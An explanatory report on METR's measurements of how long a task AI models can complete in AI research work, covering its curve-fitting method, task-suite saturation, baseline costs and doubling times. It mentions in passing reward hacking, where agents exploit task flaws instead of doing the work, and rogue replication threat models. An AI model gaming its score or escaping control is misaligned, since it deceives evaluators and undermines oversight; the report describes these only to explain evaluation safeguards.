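# METR's November 2026 measurements of how well public AI models do AI research work

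## What did METR publish, and what is a time horizon?

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and informs the public about their capabilities and risks. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post by eleven of its researchers on how well current models do AI R&D, the research and engineering by which developers make new AI models. They found that the best models' time horizon, a measure of how long a task they can manage, is doubling about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Those are checkable tasks, which a program can score quickly and objectively. Models are also improving on judgment tasks, where an expert has to assess the result, but they remain weaker at these. METR's staff considered none of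 the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage.

METR has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and these companies have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter use. It also partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) places its research on AI R&D automation in the same workstream as its research on autonomous capabilities. Both are meant to better predict which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems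 they have built.

AI R&D gets this attention because of a possible feedback loop. If AI models do part of the work of building their successors, those successors will arrive sooner and may do a larger part. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months. This result is theoretical, and only some economic models produce it. Still, AI developers themselves have named AI R&D a key capability to monitor because of what such a speed-up could mean for national security and society.

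The November post covers only public models, those that outsiders can use. This is in line with the policy in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running estimates, which is to publish a figure once the model is public and METR is confident in it. METR faces more restrictions on evidence about internal models, which only their developers can use. Two weeks before the November post, METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR can show much more of its evidence for public models, but a developer's own researchers may already be working with something stronger than any model in the post.

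### From timed people to a single number

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of problems a model solves, which is hard to relate to real work. METR published an alternative in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that designers often choose problems because current models fail them, which biases comparisons with people, and that models outgrow each new benchmark too quickly for old and recent models to be compared on the same scale. This matters for policy as well as science, because many developers have committed to using measurements of specific capabilities to decide what safeguards a model needs.

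Kwa and colleagues proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which the model is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. METR also publishes a horizon for an 80% success rate.

To measure how long its tasks take people, METR hires contractors and times them on most of the tasks. A timed attempt is a baseline, and the person who makes it is a baseliner. The baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average based on ratios. If one person needs one hour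 and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task, where an ordinary average would give two and a half hours. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

METR then turns the model into an agent by connecting it to a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, such as a command line, and lets it work through a task in many steps. Staff adjust this set-up on a small group of practice tasks, then launch six independent runs for each task in the main set, each with a limit on time and tokens. Afterwards they check for reward hacking, where an agent earns its score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the work. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide which ones to re-score. The roughly one thousand runs should take about a day in theory, but things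 break, and an evaluation takes at least a week or two.

METR now has, for each model, a human time and a success rate for every task. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to the decline. The curve is logistic, the S-shaped function that statisticians commonly use for outcomes that are either success or failure, and its input is the logarithm of human time. On a logarithmic scale the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from four hours to eight. The formula is

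P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where P is the chance that the agent succeeds and t is the time a person needs for the task. The fit supplies the other two numbers. One is h, the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the bracket is zero, exp(0) is 1, and P is one half. The other is b, the slope. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success, the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, by exp(−b). With a large b, the agent does nearly everything below its horizon and almost nothing above it. With a small b the decline is gentle and spreads over tasks of very different lengths.

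Kwa and colleagues took the idea from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, in which analysts estimate the difficulty of each question from people's answers. METR instead uses the time a task takes humans as a stand-in for its difficulty, so it only has to estimate the model's ability when fitting the curve. The 2025 paper also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. A model's results within a family tend to be correlated, so ten variants of a crossword puzzle provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks.

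### A worked example

METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since surpassed, illustrate the curve. METR put the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* on the internet forum LessWrong.

Two points on the curve determine its slope, b. At an 80% chance of success the odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. In the formula, this equals b × log₂(137/25), or 2.45b, so b is about 0.56. For a task that takes a person eight hours (480 minutes), log₂(137/480) is −1.81. Multiplying by b gives −1.01, so P is 1/(1 + exp(1.01)), or about 27%. The same arithmetic gives the other rows here.

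| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

An agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. One agent with a 50% horizon of more than two hours failed one in five 25-minute tasks, but had a better than one-in-four chance of completing a task that takes a person a full working day. The 80% horizon is therefore more useful to anyone who needs reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that it was roughly one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon across the models they tested.

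The time horizon falls much further at higher success rates. On this curve, GPT-5 would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of less than half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar.

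These figures are less exact than they look. When METR later compared its old and new estimates, it gave GPT-5's original horizon a confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes, a roughly fourfold range. The fitting can also introduce errors. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had recently corrected its regularisation, a statistical penalty that constrains the values a fit can take. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

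The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed that assumption, using 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in that flat range, so the slope in the example, and everything that follows from it, is probably only a rough guide.

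### Common misreadings

People often misinterpreted METR's original plot of time horizons, and Newsroom America, again following *MIT Technology Review*, attributes this to the complexity of METR's measures. Much of the confusion is about whose time the horizon refers to. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a co-author of the 2025 paper, starts from METR's estimate of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and asks what it means. The estimate refers to the time a person would take to do the same task, not how long the agent can work alone. According to METR, when agents succeed they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite it, and partly because they need to look up less. METR reports no standard running time for agents because the time depends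 heavily on the company hosting the model and on the set-up.

The 50% is also ambiguous. An agent could reach it by reliably doing half of all tasks of a given length, or by having an even chance on each of them. In practice, it is a mix of the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some of its failures, and a user can't tell from the horizon alone which kind of task they have.

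METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because many people, or many copies of a model, could divide them up. Its typical task of several hours is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The horizon applies mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the fields most of METR's tasks come from. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth from quite different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs, with a clear specification, an automatic score and no need to consult or persuade anyone. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16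 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. This suggests that messiness affects the length of the horizon more than its growth rate.

A baseliner is also new to the project, like an expert freelancer on the first day. Regular staff know the code, remember earlier faults and understand what their organisation wants. When Kwa and colleagues tested a small set of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, a task that counts as two hours on METR's scale might take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents considerably less work than an established employee does in a full day. METR thinks its timings probably overstate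 how long experts need, for much the same reason, although the comparison between agents and baseliners is fair because the agents lack the same background.

### The March 2025 paper

In the 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks to place GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than continue a text, on the same scale as agents that work for hours. Of these tasks, 97 came from HCAST, a METR collection, and take people from one minute to around 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench and are open-ended machine learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. The remaining 66 were new questions about single steps in a programmer's work, which people answer in 1 to 30 seconds. The researchers could use these short questions to measure models from before 2023.

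A three-second task might be to identify which of four files is a shell script. A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia, and a nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics processor. According to the paper, tasks start to resemble independent pieces of paid work at about an hour.

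Baseliners made more than 800 attempts on these tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers then tested 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025, computed a horizon for each, and plotted the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. The points lay close to a straight line, which on such a scale means exponential growth. The best models' horizon doubled about every seven months (the "doubling time"), a rate that slightly more than triples it each year. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use.

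METR tried other shapes for the trend. Growth by a constant amount each year fitted the data much worse, and so did a hyperbolic curve, on which the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date. An S-shaped trend that levels off wasn't useful either, because the data showed no slowdown and small changes in the measurements would have greatly changed the predicted ceiling.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every horizon in the paper were ten times too long, perhaps because the tasks are much tidier than real work, the trend line would move down but keep its slope. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so each milestone would arrive about two years later than plotted. An error in the doubling time would matter more, because its effect grows with every year of extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues saw signs that growth had sped up in 2024. By naively extrapolating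 the trend, they predicted a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. They warned that the forecast could be wrong if the growth rate changed or because their tasks differ from real ones.

### The revised tasks of January 2026

METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 and named the result Time Horizon 1.1, or TH1.1. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The tasks it removed or revised generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that made reward hacking easy. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, and found that the switch accounted for only a small share of the changes in its estimates.

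Some of those changes were large. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 289 to 320. The estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Nearly all the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, but older models' estimates fell and newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. A doubling time of 131 days multiplies the horizon by about seven each year. The doubling time for the trend from 2019 onward stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. The revision probably explains why Newsroom America says the original plot showed a doubling every four months. That matches TH1.1's figure for models since 2023, whereas the March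 2025 paper gave seven months.

METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. A time horizon always depends on the set of tasks used to measure it, so comparing figures from two versions of the suite needs some care.

The revision narrowed the uncertainty in the estimates for strong models but still left it wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates of how long people would take on the other 26. The long tasks mattered most for measuring the newest models, and there were soon too few of them. In March 2026, after joining METR, Cotra (2026) called the suite nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She meant that the best models failed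 so few of its tasks that METR could barely use it to tell them apart.

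## Why could the earlier tasks no longer measure the newest models?

When most AI benchmarks saturate, the scores bunch up under a ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't go much higher without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Time horizons have no such ceiling, so when METR's task suite saturates, the estimates keep rising, but their margins of error become so wide that they mean little.

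### How a task suite runs out

If a model is almost certain to pass a task, the result adds almost no information about where the 50% point on METR's curve lies. In a logistic fit, the amount a task contributes to locating that point is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of success. That is 0.25 for a task at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. One task near the 50% point therefore contributes about as much as 25 tasks that the model passes 99% of the time. As models improve, they become almost certain to pass more of the suite. Unless METR has longer tasks to replace the ones they pass, the estimate comes to depend on a handful of results.

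An invented example shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose a suite has twelve tasks, two each of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and a model tries each task once. Setting the slope b to 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, keeps the arithmetic simple, because each doubling of task length then halves the odds of success and METR's formula reduces to P = h / (h + t). The best-fitting horizon h is the one at which the twelve predicted chances of success add up to the number of tasks the model passed.

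| Tasks passed, out of 12 (invented) | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 6 | 5.7 hours |
| 7 | 8.8 hours |
| 8 | 14 hours |
| 9 | 24 hours |
| 10 | 43 hours |
| 11 | 105 hours |
| 12 | no finite value |

If a model that passes six tasks also passes, on a second try, a 16-hour task it had failed, its horizon rises by about three hours. If a model that has failed only the two 32-hour tasks passes one of them on a second try, its horizon rises by 62 hours. Part of the difference arises because doubling a longer horizon adds more hours. But the proportional change is larger too, since the first model's horizon grows by a little over half, while the second's grows 2.4-fold. A model that passes every task has no finite horizon, because raising the horizon estimate always improves the fit a little.

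Adding longer tasks would fix this. If the invented suite also had two 64-hour tasks and two 128-hour tasks, going from 11 passes to 12 would raise the horizon from 38 hours to 59. METR's real fit is more complicated because METR runs each task several times and also estimates the slope, so the horizon also depends on which task's result changes.

The same weakness affects METR's confidence intervals. To calculate one, METR draws random samples from its data (first families of similar tasks, then tasks, then single attempts), fits a new curve to each sample, and measures how much the resulting horizons vary. If a model fails only a few long tasks, some of the samples will contain hardly any of those tasks, and the horizons fitted to those samples will be much higher. This stretches the upper end of the interval much more than the lower end.

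### January to May 2026

According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range the best models of 2025 had reached. The essay adds that the topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could inflate its model's measured time horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

On 22 January 2026, METR (2026) published a note on the limits of the method by a main author of the 2025 paper. The author wrote that error bars had historically been about a factor of two in each direction and were getting worse as the task suite began to saturate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval on the original tasks ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. According to the note, METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able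 to do in one or two years, which helps explain why such suites soon become outdated.

A week later METR released TH1.1, whose additional long tasks narrowed that interval. At the time, METR (2026) acknowledged that the new suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human completion times.

That improvement lasted about three weeks. On 20 February METR added Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was 5.5 times the estimate, compared with 2.3 times for Opus 4.5 on the same suite. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, including four reliably, and never solved the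 other five. No task in the suite was longer than about 30 hours. One of the hardest, in Lee's account, was to fix the control program of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. His colleague David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 14.5-hour figure probably predates METR's March correction to its curve fitting.

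METR later found the same sensitivity in real data when it recalculated every model's horizon without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the handful of research problems in RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed one of these on every attempt, while Opus 4.5 had failed it every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% for Opus 4.5 to 86–100% for Opus 4.6.

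One possible explanation is that Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 on the published tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench problems mostly involve optimising something, such as a program's speed or a model's accuracy, and Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at this. METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. If so, neither 12 hours nor 7 is the right answer, since both depend on which tasks METR happened to have.

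The noise also makes it hard to say how fast models were improving. Opus 4.6's estimate was about twice that of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. On METR's chart this looked like a sharp acceleration. Lee concluded that Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In its January note, METR had already warned against reading much into small gaps between models, such as whether a new one is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and by February even a doubling was hard to interpret.

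In its progress report for December to February, METR described the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated". On 8 May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its page of estimates and posted the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." At the time, METR had no horizon for several other recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Its general explanation for such gaps is limited capacity.

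A month before METR's measurement, Donahue (2026), working outside METR, predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos. He had compared models' overall capability scores with METR's estimates of their horizons, and extended the relationship to the new model. Among 14 recent models, the capability scores accounted for about 98% of the variation in horizons. But the prediction depended on the accuracy of METR's estimates, and the longest at the time, for Opus 4.6, was also among the least certain. METR could not have confirmed or refuted the prediction either, because its task suite had become unreliable for horizons of about that length.

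### Losing the upper bound

A saturated suite can still show a model's minimum level of ability. Opus 4.6 completed tasks that would take a person more than a day of work, and unless it cheated, the lack of harder tasks doesn't weaken that evidence. But METR could no longer rule out that a model was far more capable. A model that would fail nearly every 60-hour task and one that would pass most of them could get similar results on a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours.

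Safety assessments had relied on that second kind of evidence. In November 2025, METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and asked whether further development over the next six months could lead to either of two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, or "rogue replication", where an AI system obtains and defends the resources it needs to run independently of people.

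METR measured the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected the horizon forward using a range of plausible growth rates estimated from OpenAI's earlier models, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before the release. METR took as its worst case for each future date the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. This was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR believed that most other reasonable projection methods would stay below 20 hours.

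Finally, METR considered what a horizon below 20 hours meant for the two dangers. Such an agent would still fail more than half the time at tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, and more than a fifth of the time on many day-long tasks. A tenfold speed-up would need close to full automation of engineering, because in at least some areas, checking and correcting an AI's code in detail takes more than a tenth as long as a person would take to write it. METR had also found that agents do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks, so it treated the benchmark as a rough upper bound on what they could do in practice. It concluded that both dangers were unlikely and that the risk was very low, provided there was no sudden break in the trend.

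This argument also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify, for example that OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model. Above all, the argument needed a believable upper limit on the model's current horizon, and METR checked carefully that it had one. It judged that the suite was not yet saturated, although models still failed only a few tasks.

To see how long a horizon the suite could measure, METR built a hypothetical "composite" agent that matched the best agent's result on every task. Its horizon was about 10 hours. Some of the remaining failures occurred because tasks were ambiguous or required tools the agent lacked. After METR removed seven problematic tasks, the composite's horizon rose to 15 hours 35 minutes. METR warned that this method is biased upward, since it picks the luckiest agent on each task after the fact, and thought that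 no real combination of agents could come close to the composite's performance with one attempt per task.

Three months later, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR was by then using the larger TH1.1 suite, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, but the two show how quickly the margin below the 20-hour limit disappeared. The Opus 4.6 estimate doesn't refute the worst-case projection of 13 hours 25 minutes, which covered only OpenAI's models. But METR could not have made the same argument about Opus 4.6, because the top of its interval, 66 hours, was already more than three times the limit. To argue that the model's successors would stay below 20 hours, METR would first have had to show that Opus 4.6 itself was below 20 hours, which it could no longer do with the suite.

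A high upper limit such as 66 hours is a sign of missing evidence, and few people would have read it as a likely value. METR could still argue that the true figure was lower, based on its experience with a model or its results on other tests. But such arguments depend more on judgment and are harder for outsiders to check than a list of tasks that a model failed.

There was also little reason to expect the remaining room to last. In January Cotra had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she thought it would be over 100 hours on the kinds of software tasks in METR's suite, if METR could measure it. She doubted that her colleagues could, because tasks that long are slow and expensive to make, and models might become too capable for them before the end of the year.

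## How did METR build and time tasks that take people weeks?

To measure the newest models, METR needed tasks that they would still often fail. Newsroom America reports that the November update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in its earlier suites. METR estimates that the longest task in TH2, the new set of checkable tasks, would take 200 hours of skilled work, or five working weeks. The longest task in the earlier TH1.1 suite took about 30 hours. METR also added a few judgment tasks, such as designing a new AI evaluation, which its researchers score.

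Even when the best horizon is 27 hours, 200-hour tasks are useful because, with enough of them, METR could distinguish a model with that horizon from one with a 200-hour horizon, which it could no longer do with TH1.1. The model with the 27-hour horizon would complete a 200-hour task about one time in six, if its success rate fell as gradually as GPT-5's did as tasks got longer, while the other would complete it half the time.

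Models may soon exceed the range that TH2 can measure reliably. METR considered TH1.1 unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, a little over half the length of its longest task. If the same ratio held for TH2, its limit would be about 107 hours. That is two doublings above 27 hours, or about seven months of progress at the rate METR measured. This estimate is rough because the real limit depends on how many of the new tasks are near the maximum length.

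### What makes a task long

METR excludes work that people could easily divide up, so plenty of work that takes five weeks would not count as a 200-hour task. METR gives the example of searching for scattered facts in a text of ten million words. Translating forty unrelated documents would not count either.

METR's earlier tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, which are harder to provide for tasks this long. Over five weeks on a real project, most people would ask colleagues for advice, discover that the original request was unclear and perhaps change the goal. A task designer has to remove all of this and still leave five weeks of connected work.

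### Finding and paying the experts

For the new tasks, METR looked for people much more specialised than its earlier baseliners. Matt Putz, who wrote the November post with Kinniment and colleagues, has described asking language models who in the world was best qualified for a task, then offering those people $200 to $350 an hour.

At these rates, the cost of timing people rises quickly with the length of the task:

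| Length of task | One baseline | Two baselines for each of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,600–$2,800 | $160,000–$280,000 |
| 32 hours | $6,400–$11,200 | $640,000–$1.12 million |
| 200 hours | $40,000–$70,000 | $4 million–$7 million |

In early 2026, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity used the middle case to argue that measurement was becoming too expensive. Two baselines for each of fifty 32-hour tasks take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which the researcher thought would easily cost more than a million dollars. That implies a rate of more than $312 an hour, towards the top of Putz's range. The estimate excludes the cost of creating the tasks.

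The March 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. That many hours would cover only twelve attempts at a 200-hour task.

Some of those attempts would probably fail. METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts, because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with how long the task takes. A failed attempt at a one-hour task adds little to the cost, but if one in three attempts at a 200-hour task failed after the full 200 hours, each usable timing would cost $60,000 to $105,000.

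Baselines are slow as well as expensive, and the models keep improving while the baseliners work. Someone working full time needs five weeks for a 200-hour task, during which the best models' horizon would grow by about 25% at the current rate. Leading experts usually have other jobs, and one who could spare ten hours a week would need 20 weeks. By then the horizon would be about 2.4 times as long. METR can time several people at once, but it can't shorten any one attempt. A suite whose tasks all had proper baselines might therefore be close to saturation by the time METR finished it.

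### Estimates in place of timings

METR has formal baselines for three tasks that are relatively easy to check. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and METR acknowledges this limitation in its report, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The problem had already begun with TH1.1. According to Cotra, the times for its longest tasks were more often "guesstimated" than measured.

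The calculation uses estimated times in the same way as measured ones. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that the curve fit in METR's standard analysis treats each human time as exactly known. A task that several people completed in about eight hours gets a single number, and so does a task that nobody has completed but that an expert thinks would take 200 hours. If the expert is wrong by a factor of two, the second task could take 100 hours or 400.

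Recruiting exceptional people also changes what an hour on METR's scale means. METR has acknowledged that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners it used for its earlier tasks. If a typical professional needs 200 hours for a task and the best-qualified person in the world needs 100, a model that can just manage the task gets a horizon of 200 hours if METR timed the first person, but only 100 if it timed the second. ErnestScribbler warns that using stronger baseliners on harder tasks could also distort the doubling time, but lacked the data to test this.

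### Running the models

The models METR tested for the update include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR doesn't promise to cover every notable model. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks from autonomous AI, and on its page of running estimates it warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable models.

That page also explains how METR ran models on TH1.1. Staff first have to get the model working reliably. For an unreleased model, they set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface. For an open-source model, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and doesn't keep any data, because most of METR's tasks are private.

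Staff then choose the scaffold. The options include ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and the developers' own coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Staff adjust the set-up on separate practice tasks because tuning an agent on the scored tasks would make it look better than it is.

Running each task in the main set six times gives a better idea of how reliably the agent completes it, but can't replace additional tasks. If a task suits one model unusually well, that model may pass all six times, and METR still knows little about how it would do on other work of the same length.

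An agent that reaches its time or token limit fails the task, even if it would have finished with a larger budget, so METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. A limit that is generous for an eight-hour task could be far too low for one that takes a person five weeks. If METR set the limit too low for the longest tasks, the time horizon would reflect the budget as well as the model's ability.

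Longer tasks also slow down the evaluation. Even at five times a person's speed, an agent would need 40 hours for a 200-hour task. METR can do many runs in parallel, but an agent must take the steps of each run in order, so the evaluation would take longer than the one day it should in theory take on TH1.1. A fault late in a 40-hour run would also waste much more work than one in a short run.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to check for reward hacking. These checks matter most on the longest tasks, because when a suite has few long tasks, a single undetected hack can raise a model's measured time horizon by many hours.

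## How long are the tasks that public models now complete, and how fast is that growing?

Kinniment and colleagues found that public models have 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on TH2. That is more than three working days for a skilled person, and well above 16 hours, the longest time horizon for which METR trusts TH1.1.

Faisal, citing the technology news outlet The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (40 hours). The article gives no success rate or task suite, so it's hard to treat this as a second measurement of the horizon. It can't be a dependable TH1.1 result, since no task in that suite takes 40 hours. It is compatible with the 27-hour figure, because a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 42% of 40-hour tasks if its success rate fell as gradually with task length as GPT-5's did.

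*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a third figure, 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. It is a conversion to METR's scale from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale, much like Donahue's earlier prediction for Mythos. The figure is close to METR's result but does not confirm it, because nobody ran a model on long tasks to get it. Naam also compares it with company figures for an 80% success rate, so it may be an 80% horizon. If so, the matching 50% horizon would be about 130 hours, using the one-to-five ratio that Kwa and colleagues found, which is nearly five times what METR measured on TH2.

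If roughly the same ratio holds for the new models, one with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours, less than a working day. The table below uses the slope of 0.56 from the GPT-5 example to compare that model with one that has a 27-hour horizon and a future one that has a 200-hour horizon.

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5 (2 hours 17 minutes) | 27-hour horizon | 200-hour horizon |
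|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 66% | 93% | 99% |
| 8 hours | 27% | 73% | 93% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 42% | 79% |
| 200 hours | 3% | 17% | 50% |

By this calculation, the chance of completing a full day's task has risen from about one in four to nearly three in four since GPT-5. The calculation takes its slope from an older model's results on different tasks, so the percentages for the newer models are only illustrative.

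### Models and people on the same tasks

METR also compared models directly with skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks. Models usually match or beat the people it tested.

In an optimisation task, the agent tries to improve a number, such as a program's running time, so two attempts can both succeed and still differ in quality. METR used one in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. In this task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun (METR, 2026), the agent works on a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. This is a small piece of real AI R&D, because developers also look for ways to train models more cheaply. The evaluation included four other tasks, and METR had access to the model for ten business days.

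Models can match skilled people and still fail half of all 27-hour tasks, because people fail long tasks too. METR leaves those human failures out when it calculates how long a task takes. If half of the qualified people who tried a task would give up or get it wrong, a model that succeeds half the time does as well as they do. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mark the task length at which people become better than models.

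The comparison also depends on how much time and computing power each side gets. A person with two days to speed up a program will usually get further than someone with an afternoon, and an agent with more tokens can try more ideas. Because baseliners are new to each project, the result is good evidence about well-defined work that a company could hand to an outside specialist, but weaker evidence about work its own researchers do on code they know well.

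### A doubling every 3.6 months

Across TH1.1 and TH2, the best models' horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. This means it grows about tenfold a year, with a range from fivefold to a little over fiftyfold.

Forecasts vary widely across the interval, even though it looks fairly narrow in months. After one year of growth, a 27-hour horizon would become about 270 hours at the central rate, about 150 hours (a little less than a working month) at the slow end, and about 1,400 hours (more than eight working months) at the fast end. Even this range assumes a constant growth rate.

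METR has published several doubling times, which cover different tasks and models. The TH1.1 rates are from January, when METR released that suite.

| Tasks and models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
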